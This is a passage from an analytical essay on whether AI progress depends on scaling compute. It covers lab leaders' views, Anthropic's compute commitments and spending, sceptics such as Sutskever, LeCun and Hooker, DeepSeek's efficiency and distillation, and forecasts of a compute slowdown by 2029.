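Amodei comes closest to saying that scale is sufficient, though his "big blob of compute" hypothesis also includes broad data and a suitable objective. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he said pretraining was still producing gains. He was almost certain that models would also improve at tasks that are hard to check, because he already saw much of what they learn from checkable tasks carry over to those tasks.

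Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar claim in *Three Observations*, an essay from February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that spending more seems to bring continuous and predictable gains. His claim implies that scale keeps working, but not that it is sufficient, because gains that grow with the logarithm of spending may not reach a given goal at a price anyone can pay. He also counts data and inference compute among the resources, so his claim could hold even if pretraining stalled, as it largely had at OpenAI when he wrote. In November 2026 OpenAI credited its faster pretraining progress to research as well as compute.

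Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is closer to the weak view. He treats scale as necessary for AGI but doubts that it is enough. In December 2025 he said that developers must push the scaling of current systems to the maximum, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. He also suspected that AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs.

The other three labs have mostly described plans and results, so their views on how much progress depends on scale are harder to classify. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining on a cluster of 200,000 chips, which shows confidence in scaling that kind of training. In the same month Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would invest hundreds of billions of dollars in compute to build superintelligence. He also promised researchers at Meta's new lab by far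 the most compute per person, which would support experiments as much as large final training runs. Meta was reportedly offering some of those researchers more than $100 million each, which suggests it thinks ideas matter too.

DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known for getting good results at low cost, made the most specific statement. In its December 2025 report on the model V3.2, it said the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of the leading proprietary models because it was trained with less compute, and that it planned to close the gap by scaling up pretraining. It also said V3.2 needed longer reasoning to match the best models' answers, and proposed to fix that by making the reasoning more efficient.

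All six labs want more compute and expect it to help. Only Amodei comes close to saying that it is enough, and none of the labs has published an estimate of how much slower its progress would be without additional compute.

### How large the commitments are

The labs' spending looks more uniform than their statements. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up 77 per cent on 2025, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. These totals cover far more than AI research, including data centres for cloud customers and Amazon's warehouses.

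Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. OpenAI expects to share the costs of Stargate, its $500 billion infrastructure plan, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column, OpenAI and Anthropic are together expected to spend $1.3 trillion through the end of 2030.

Anthropic has disclosed the most detail because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. In a confidential prospectus, the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report from September 2026.

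| Partner | Amount ($ billion) | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | Equipment leases, largely non-cancelable |
| Google | at least 111.1 | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | at least 110 | Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity |
| xAI | up to 84.5 | Largely cancelable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | Non-cancelable unless Microsoft breaches the contract |
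| AMD | more than 20 | Expected value of a supply agreement |

The six amounts add up to $518.2 billion, but "at least" is a little misleading because the total includes the maximum value of the xAI deal, most of which Anthropic could cancel. Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $413.7 billion, or about 80 per cent of the total, which matches the share Reuters describes as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

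Later totals are higher. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* added up the deals in the public prospectus of October 2026 and got $782 billion to $807 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, relaying a Fortune report, gives $895.4 billion through 2045 from an updated version. Some of the increase is real, such as a larger deal for Nvidia chips with xAI's parent company. But the totals cover different periods and mix guaranteed payments with optional ones, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating them as interchangeable.

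The October prospectus does not disclose the total. It says only that part of it falls before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, so a forecaster can't tell how much of the headline sum belongs to 2027 to 2029. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Anthropic's compute bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $22 billion a year, so even partial delivery would be a large increase.

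The second is double counting. Anthropic rents much of its capacity from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which buy chips and build data centres partly to supply it. The same chips can be counted in both their $725 billion and Anthropic's commitments, so adding the two would overstate how much compute is on the way.

### Serving customers or improving models

A company could sign all these contracts without expecting scale to improve its models, if it had more customers than it could serve. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, makes roughly this argument. Inc. Russia reports that he thinks a shortage of compute for running models is holding the market back, and that progress at the frontier could slow by 20 to 30 per cent without changing the economics, since companies could keep growing by finding more users and giving agents longer tasks. Menlo's stake in Anthropic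 is worth about $14 billion, which gives Murphy a motive to play down a slowdown, but his argument doesn't depend on the stake.

Anthropic's own justification is partly of this kind. In the prospectus passage quoted by Reuters, Anthropic says that demand for advanced AI will be "limited principally by the availability of compute", which is a claim about sales. Elsewhere in the prospectus, it describes specialised computing resources as critically important for developing, training, improving and deploying models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. That description doesn't separate or rank these uses.

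Past spending is more informative. Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to estimate where Anthropic's compute went (in billions of dollars, with the growth calculated from the other columns):

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3-fold |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | 5.4-fold |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9-fold |
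| Total | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8-fold |

Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of the total in 2026, down from 44 per cent a year earlier. At least 66 per cent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, as did about 70 per cent of the increase. The common objection that AI spending mostly buys capacity to serve customers therefore does not hold for Anthropic's recent spending, though it may hold for the capacity Anthropic has on order.

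Anthropic made this choice even though it says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was almost seven times what it spent on serving customers. Additional spending would probably have brought in less per dollar, and some chips may not suit both research and serving customers. But Anthropic must think its research is very valuable if it gives up sales like these to do it.

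Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep releasing better models. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If it stopped, customers could move to a competitor within months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems do the research that produces their successors. On that plan, some of the research compute runs Claude as a researcher, so research spending pays for inference as well as training.

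None of this shows whether Anthropic's improvements come from larger final runs or from better methods. At other labs, final runs have used only a small part of research and development compute, and Anthropic doesn't disclose its own split. The spending is decent evidence that Anthropic's managers think progress needs a lot of compute, whether for final runs or for other research and development. That belief is closer to the slowdown claim than to the other two.

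### Whether a large bet is a well-informed one

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei said Anthropic was spending more cautiously than the largest technology companies because even a slight miscalculation could sink the firm. Its minimum purchase commitments nevertheless rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $266 billion by mid-2026, not counting equipment leases. A simple explanation is that Anthropic could afford to commit more, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year before, though it may also have learned something about scaling in those six months.

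Suppliers also carry some of the risk. Broadcom has agreed to cover up to about $43 billion of the loss on one $63 billion lease deal if Anthropic can't pay, and AMD has committed to buying up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock. Suppliers want to sell chips, so a contract they help finance is weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes than one Anthropic pays for entirely with its own money.

Investors can also all be wrong at once, and the Bloomberg Opinion column gives the example of the fibre-optic cables that companies laid during the dot-com boom. Demand for the cables came too late for many of the people who had paid for them. If AI follows the same path, the data centres will be built and used, but perhaps only after their first owners have lost a great deal of money. The contracts are therefore much better evidence of how much compute there will be in 2028 than of what anyone will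 achieve with it.

### What the dissenters deny

Ilya Sutskever is the most prominent dissenter because he did so much to establish scaling. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised about $3 billion. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling" and said the field was returning to an age of research. His main complaint is that models learn less efficiently than people do, and he thinks fixing this requires fundamental research instead of ever larger models (The Decoder, 2025).

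Many readers took this to mean that scaling had stopped working, so Sutskever clarified that scaling current technology would keep delivering improvements, but that something important would still be missing. In the interview he also expected researchers in the new age to have big computers, though he doubted they would need the largest ones, since the first Transformer experiments ran on a few dozen chips at most. This challenges the slowdown claim, because if the missing idea needs only modest experiments, freezing the largest budgets might not delay it much.

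Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years to start a company. He thinks that language models can't reach human-level intelligence at any size because they learn too little about the physical world, and he wants to build systems that learn to predict what will happen in it. He goes further than Sutskever by arguing that larger language models are already bringing diminishing returns, though such returns can still be worth having. His new systems will presumably need large amounts of video and compute too. His departure is weaker evidence about the science than his arguments are, because Meta had reorganised its AI work around a new laboratory under a different leader a few months earlier.

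Many others in the field also doubt that scale is enough. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was whether scaling would be enough to reach a distant goal, so a respondent who expected scale to supply most of the next three years' progress, and then to run out, would have answered "unlikely". Hassabis might have too, given his guess about further breakthroughs. Developers have since added far more reinforcement learning to their "current approaches", and some respondents might now regard that as the new idea they thought was missing.

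Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, expressed the typical position in late 2024. He told TIME that scaling alone might be insufficient and that every tenfold increase in scale requires different innovations, but that progress needn't slow overall. This view is compatible with both the AAAI majority's answer and continued spending on chips.

### Commercial interest and shared beliefs

Labs are raising money, which is an obvious reason to discount what they say. A company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres benefits if investors believe that data centres produce intelligence. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor applied the same reasoning to Sutskever in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published on their site AI Snake Oil in December 2024. They wrote that he had an incentive to promote scaling while at OpenAI, but at Safe Superintelligence he has to convince investors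 that a company with much less capital can compete, and he now talks about the limits of pretraining.

Academics have interests as well. Narayanan and colleagues say one benefit of an end to model scaling is that university researchers and start-ups could compete with big companies on a fairly even footing. Many of the AAAI respondents work at universities and would gain from the same change. These incentives don't show that anyone is wrong, but almost everyone in this debate has a stake in it.

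Public statements can also be imprecise in ways that favour the speaker. In the February interview, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had gone from $1 billion to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. The prospectus gives nearly $4.6 billion for that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). He was probably using the annualised rate at the end of the year, as fast-growing companies commonly do, but a listener could easily have thought the year's revenue was about twice what it was. For forecasting, the filing is generally more reliable than the interview, since a company can be sued over a misleading prospectus.

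Commercial interest doesn't explain everything the leaders say. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Such a warning may advertise how powerful the products are, but it also invites regulation, which companies don't usually want shortly before they sell shares.

A subtler problem is that the labs' leaders share a history. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where several worked on GPT-3 and the first scaling laws. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Musk co-founded it before starting xAI. People who believed in scaling were also more likely to join these companies, while sceptics tended to stay away or leave, as LeCun did. So when the leaders of three labs agree, they may be repeating a conclusion that a small group of colleagues reached around 2020. They have seen a lot of new evidence since then, but they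 had already committed their careers to scaling, which may have affected how they interpreted it.

### The 2024 reversal and the value of private data

Narayanan and colleagues go further and argue that people should stop deferring to insiders. Their main example is from autumn 2024. For more than a year, industry leaders had assured people that model scaling would continue. Then three news reports described disappointing runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and within weeks the new story was that model scaling was dead and inference scaling would replace it. According to the essay, very little new information justified the change, and OpenAI's o1 had simply given companies a way to admit their problems without embarrassment. The essay also warned that it was too early to declare model scaling dead, and the renewed pretraining gains of 2026 have borne that out.

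The charge fits Sutskever, who told Reuters in 2024 that the 2010s had been the age of scaling. A year later he dated that age from 2020 to 2025, which suggests that these labels are not very precise. The charge doesn't fit Amodei, who was still defending scaling in late 2024. TIME quoted his remark that "at every stage of scaling, there are always arguments" against it. OpenAI's base models had stopped improving much, and reasoning models were a better use of compute at the time, so leaders who shifted their emphasis were following the evidence, though the earlier assurances are harder to defend.

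Second, the essay argues that private data gives insiders a lead of at most a few months, because so many companies are close to the frontier and some publish their models. A lead that short matters little for a forecast three years ahead. The essay adds that technical expertise is as common in universities as in companies, and that whether scaling continues depends largely on whether it makes business sense.

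OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss suggest that insiders' lead can be longer. When outsiders first saw the figures in November 2026, people at OpenAI had known about the renewed gains for about nine months, and about the flat period before them for much longer. Until then, everyone else had to infer both from how released products behaved. The earlier knowledge would have helped people at OpenAI forecast the next year or two.

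But insiders' data helps the public only if they share it. During the flat period, OpenAI's leaders could see their own loss curve and still spoke of continuous and predictable gains. Altman's wording was broad enough to be defensible, because reasoning models were improving fast, but it gave the public no way to learn that pretraining had stalled. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to published measurements than to a leader's general confidence, even if the leader has better data than they do.

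Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Sutskever's company would benefit if large budgets stopped mattering, yet he says that scaling will keep improving models. DeepSeek is known for getting strong results from limited resources, yet it blamed a gap in V3.2's knowledge on a shortage of training compute. That is also a convenient excuse for a company with limited access to the best chips, but it can be tested. If DeepSeek trains a larger model on similar data and the gap remains, its explanation was wrong.

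## Smaller models and developers with less compute

DeepSeek says its models lag in knowledge because it is short of compute, but it has stayed within months of the leading labs with far fewer chips. Cases like this are the best evidence that scale is becoming less important. If small models keep overtaking large ones, and developers with modest budgets keep up with much richer ones, progress may depend on scale less than the leading labs' spending suggests.

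### Hooker's case

Sara Hooker's *On the Slow Death of Scaling* makes the fullest version of this argument. Hooker, who used to run the research lab of the AI company Cohere, accepts that scaling has brought large gains. She argues that the link between training compute and performance is now highly uncertain and changing fast, so more compute no longer reliably produces a better model.

Some small models outperform much larger ones. Hooker's best-known examples are Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, from her own lab, which beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. To show that these aren't flukes, Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, plotted two years of entries to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The best daily scores among models with 13 billion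 parameters or fewer rose from an average of 38.59 per cent to 77.15 per cent. Over the same period, developers submitted more and more large models that did worse than the best small one.

Hooker gives several reasons. Better data can replace parameters. In her 2025 lecture *The changing space of optimization*, she describes an experiment in which a model trained on as little as 30 per cent of the original text did better than one trained on all of it. Instruction training, retrieval and step-by-step reasoning improve a model while adding little or no training compute. Networks also contain many redundant parameters. When researchers removed 90 per cent of the parameters from ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, it lost only about 3 per cent of its performance.

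According to the redundancy argument, a network learns common patterns early and with few parameters because training minimises the average error. Hooker and her colleagues found that removing most of a network's parameters mainly reduces its performance on rare examples. Hooker concludes that developers use enormous resources to learn a small part of the data, and that the next big gain in efficiency will probably need a different architecture.

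That may be right about the compute required, but rare examples can be worth learning. Some are noise, and others involve the obscure theorems or unusual bugs that make an expert's knowledge useful. Branwen's point that the last bits of prediction are the deepest also applies to them.

Hooker's claim about the near future is milder than her title suggests. In 2024 she expected systems to keep getting bigger, at least in the short term, and in her lecture she acknowledges that the largest models rank highest on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers. She also has a stake in the question, since her start-up, Adaption Labs, raised $50 million to build models that learn continuously without expensive retraining (Fortune, 2026). She welcomes the prospect of a field that depends less on compute: "The less reliable gains from compute makes our purview as computer scientists interesting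 again" (quoted in Dubach, *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*).

### Small models that used a lot of compute

Hooker compares pairs of models by parameter count, which is only one part of scale. The table lists training compute estimated with the 6ND rule from the developers' published token counts. The last column puts the same figures into the formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, which assumes that methods and data quality stay the same.

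| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.99 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.95 |

BLOOM is a poor example of scale failing because it was trained on only about two tokens per parameter, a tenth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends. By the Chinchilla formula, an 8-billion-parameter model would match BLOOM after training on about 3.7 trillion tokens, using less than half as much compute. Cohere hasn't said how many tokens it trained Aya 23 8B on, but a small model could beat BLOOM with no improvement in method other than a better split of compute between parameters and training tokens.

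The Falcon example is more convincing. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B but only about five times the compute. The formula still predicts that Falcon should do better, but it did worse. Llama's better data, post-training and other methods must have been worth at least a fivefold increase in compute, and the two models came out only seven months apart. But some of that gap exists because Falcon was inefficient for its time. GPT-4 is older than Falcon and was still well ahead of Llama 3 8B.

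Developers have had a commercial reason to make models smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that demand after ChatGPT's release overwhelmed the companies serving these models. They responded by training smaller models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Parameter counts don't capture this increase in training scale. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion, which took 7.5 times as much compute.

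### How far behind the followers are

Newer measurements compare whole groups of developers. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months, up from its estimate of about three months in October 2025. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

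*The Price of Progress*, which Gundlach and colleagues published in November 2025, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score also falls quickly, by 5- to 10-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and competition account for part of that, and the paper attributes roughly threefold a year to better algorithms. These figures describe the price of abilities that already exist, and the best available model can get more expensive to train and run over the same period.

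A lag of a few months can reflect a large gap in compute because the frontier moves so fast. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. It grows by a factor of about 2.5 in four months and nearly 5 in seven. A developer with equally good methods should therefore trail the leaders by about four months if it has 40 per cent of their training compute, and by about ten months if it has a tenth.

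So a four-month lag is compatible with compute mattering a great deal, unless the follower has much less than 40 per cent of the leader's compute. Many followers probably do have much less. They must be making up the difference with more efficient methods or help from the leaders, or else benchmarks overstate their models' abilities. Leading labs also keep some models unreleased, and followers are further behind those than comparisons of released models show.

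The strongest open-weight models have lately come mostly from Chinese developers, so the lag is also a rough measure of how those companies are coping with American controls on chip exports. By mid-2026 they appeared to be months rather than years behind in both general ability and cyber tasks, even though two of them, Z.ai and MiniMax, each spent only a few per cent as much as OpenAI on research and development compute in 2025. But a single lag figure can hide weaknesses such as the gap in knowledge that DeepSeek reported for V3.2.

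### What DeepSeek did and what it left out

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, made many people doubt that large budgets were necessary. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with export rules. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

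The technical report says that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for about 10 to 23 per cent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek's split was similar, the compute used to develop V3 cost about $25 million to $60 million. That is far less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, but OpenAI's total covered many projects, so comparing it with the cost of one model exaggerates the difference.

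V3 was also less of a break from the trend than it seemed. By the 6ND rule, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4. V3 came out 21 months after that model and scored higher on most published tests. A sixfold reduction in compute over 21 months is just under threefold a year, almost exactly the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimate. The true gain was somewhat larger, since V3 was the better model.

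Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses DeepSeek-V3 as a real-world test of whether capabilities can advance when compute is frozen. V3 shows what a company can do with restricted hardware, but it used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3, which makes it a weaker test of progress with frozen compute. According to the same analysis, algorithmic advances also depend on compute to very different degrees. At large scale, the Transformer provides a gain equivalent to using 10 to 50 times more compute, while multi-query attention makes models cheaper to run but doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. A developer limited to GPT-3's compute budget might not have been able to use all the advances that made V3 efficient.

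DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. It scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 for OpenAI's o1, which had been released in full six weeks earlier. DeepSeek later said the reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of the cost of training V3. The low figure fits Ord's observation that early reasoning models needed very little extra training compute. The method was new and its early gains took little compute, so copying it didn't yet require a large cluster.

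### Learning from the leaders

The usual reply is that catching up with a known result takes less compute than reaching it first. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning and described its methods only in outline. But it did reveal that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to reason at length, and that scores kept rising with more of this training. A developer that knows this can skip most of the other ideas it might have tried. Leading developers use most of their research compute on trials, many of which fail, and followers don't have to repeat the failed ones.

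Followers can also use a stronger model's outputs as training data, which researchers call distillation. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek tested how much this can help by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in two ways. The model scored 47 per cent on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6 per cent after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 and no reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore closed more than three quarters of the gap between the model's score with reinforcement learning and R1's own score.

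That is probably close to the most distillation can do, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to train on. A company copying a closed competitor often sees only answers or summaries of the reasoning. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is effective and takes little compute, but that going beyond the present limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

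Any estimate of how much of the industry's catching up works this way would be a guess, because companies have no reason to publish an honest total and some training on other models' outputs is accidental. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in V3's pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them deliberately.

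Distillation also complicates Hooker's examples. She lists it among the techniques that reduce the need for compute, and one of the two papers she cites for small "students" trained by larger "teachers" introduced Aya 23, the model that beat BLOOM. One promising direction in her 2025 lecture is choosing the best teacher from a pool of models for each part of the training data. Distillation saves compute for whoever trains the student but, as with DistilBERT, that saving doesn't count the compute used to train the teachers, and the best teachers tend to be large.

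### When a fixed budget catches up

Even a developer that never increases its budget gets better models over time, because chips and methods improve. Whether these "meek" models eventually catch up with a frontier where spending keeps growing exponentially depends on how one measures performance, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026).

If computing power per dollar grows 1.36-fold a year, algorithms and data improve 2.8-fold a year, and leading developers also triple their spending each year, then the effective compute of a developer with a fixed budget grows 3.8-fold a year (1.36 × 2.8) and the frontier's grows 11.4-fold. Since ln 3.8 / ln 11.4 is about 0.55, the fixed-budget developer follows the frontier's path at 55 per cent of the frontier's speed. After ten years, it reaches the point where the frontier was after five and a half, and its lag in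 years keeps growing.

Whether its lag in performance also grows is a separate matter. Let P(C) be the score that a model with effective compute C achieves. If two developers start at C₀ and their effective compute grows by factors of a and b a year, with b larger than a, Fogelson and colleagues call the metric meek if

P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0 as the number of years, t, grows.

Every metric with a maximum that more compute can't exceed is meek, because both developers eventually get close to that maximum and the gap between them vanishes. A metric with no maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C (given some mild conditions on its shape). If a metric grows in step with log C, as Epoch AI's capability index roughly does, the gap widens by the same amount every year. If it grows in step with log log C, the gap becomes constant, and if it grows more slowly than that,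 the model with less compute catches up.

The paper illustrates this with METR's time horizon. It projects forward an older trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, and assumes that both developers started level with GPT-4 in March 2023. The table follows the paper's published calculation.

| Year | Horizon, frontier | Horizon, fixed budget | Success on 4-hour tasks, frontier | Success on 4-hour tasks, fixed budget |
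|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 24% | 11% |
| 2028 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 2031 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99% | 79% |
| 2035 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | 100% | 97% |

By 2035, the fixed-budget model has almost caught up with the frontier model on four-hour tasks, but it has fallen far behind in the length of task it can handle. An employer who checks an AI system's work every few hours would have little reason to pay for the frontier model, but one who wants to hand over a year-long project would need it. Something similar has already happened in chess. Any budget smartphone can beat the world champion, so a stronger engine gives no further advantage against human opponents, although the strongest engines still beat the weaker ones.

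The same choice arises with reliability. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time is only 0.9 percentage points more accurate than one that is right 99 per cent of the time, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes. The number of nines can grow without limit as accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

Fogelson and colleagues present their curves as stylised estimates, not forecasts. In these curves, the gap on four-hour tasks widens to a peak of about 47 percentage points in 2028 before eventually closing. The fixed-budget developer therefore falls further behind in the near term, even on the metric that suits it best.

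The model also assumes that every improvement reaches small developers in full, which is optimistic for them because leading companies keep some methods secret and some methods help mainly at large scale. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year at the small developer's scale, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues take from the MIT experiments on small runs, the small developer would progress at about 29 per cent of the frontier's speed instead of 55 per cent. The gap on a bounded metric would still close, but much later.

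By this argument, the effect of export controls depends on the kind of capability. If a dangerous ability only has to cross a fixed threshold, such as guiding a novice through a hazardous procedure, the controls will delay a country with restricted chips, but it will eventually reach that threshold. Restricting chips could preserve an advantage that depends on being better than an opponent who is also improving, for as long as the gap in compute keeps growing.

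### Leading with less compute

In this model, a developer that kept its spending at GPT-4's level would have been about 17 months behind the leaders by May 2026, but the measured lag for open-weight developers was about four months. Growing budgets explain some of the difference, and learning from the leaders probably explains some of the rest.

Smaller models that match earlier frontier models show that a given level of ability soon becomes much cheaper, which counts against the idea that scale is the only thing that matters. It doesn't follow that the leaders could have reached that level first on a follower's budget. Evidence for that would be a developer with much less compute repeatedly reaching new abilities before anyone else.

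Anthropic comes closest to being an example of a developer that competes for the lead with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, less than half of what OpenAI spent, and its models were competing for the lead. A twofold difference in compute therefore doesn't decide who is ahead. But Anthropic still spent about 19 times as much as Z.ai, and no company with a budget like Z.ai's has taken the overall lead and kept it. Compute can't be the only reason, because money also buys researchers and data.

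A lag of a few months is therefore useful for predicting when other developers will match the leaders' current models, but it is a poor guide to how fast the leaders would advance without more chips. The lag might also change if the leaders slowed down, because followers would close most of the gap within a year or so and then have no stronger model to learn from.

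## Whether progress could continue if compute growth slowed

No leading developer has had to work with a fixed stock of chips, so nobody knows how much that would slow its progress. Forecasters can still estimate the likelihood of a chip shortage and, using models of AI research, its effect. They also have to consider whether AI systems could take over so much of the research that extra chips would stop mattering.

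### How likely compute growth is to slow by 2029

The supply of new AI chips is already growing more slowly than it did in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The data show signs of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only be a lull before sales figures include Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

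The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's supply because they have taken a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute.

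That leaves them room to grow for a few years at most. If the two companies start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock grows 2.5-fold, they will need all of it after about 3.4 years, during 2029. Google, Meta and others will want to keep some chips, so the two companies should reach their limit earlier.

From then on, the leaders' compute could grow only about as fast as total supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI data centres every year, even allowing for better chips. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to pass $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029, nearly 4 per cent of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

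Money for data centres is already getting tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The companies can borrow to spend more, but lenders then have a say in how fast they build. Electricity and local consent also limit construction. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and the company expects to need more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

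Research also competes with customers for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. But chips aren't equally scarce for every use. Running AI agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. An index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* that counts both shows capacity for agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

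The supply of human-written text is a separate limit on progress. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032. After that, adding compute would improve pretraining less unless synthetic data could replace new text. Reinforcement learning is less affected by this shortage.

Compute growth at the leading developers seems more likely than not to slow by 2029, from about fourfold a year to nearer 2.5-fold, but a complete stop seems unlikely. Even if spending went flat, companies would keep adding chips. Suppose the world's stock of computing power has just grown 2.5-fold in a year, spending then stays constant, and each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power each year, roughly the historical rate. Ignoring worn-out chips, the stock would still grow about 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the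 third. The largest training runs could grow faster for a while if developers concentrated their chips. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### A forecast of METR's time horizon with less compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Their model has two equations. In the first, the horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T:

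Y = F(A · T)

The second equation describes how researchers improve A using experimental compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

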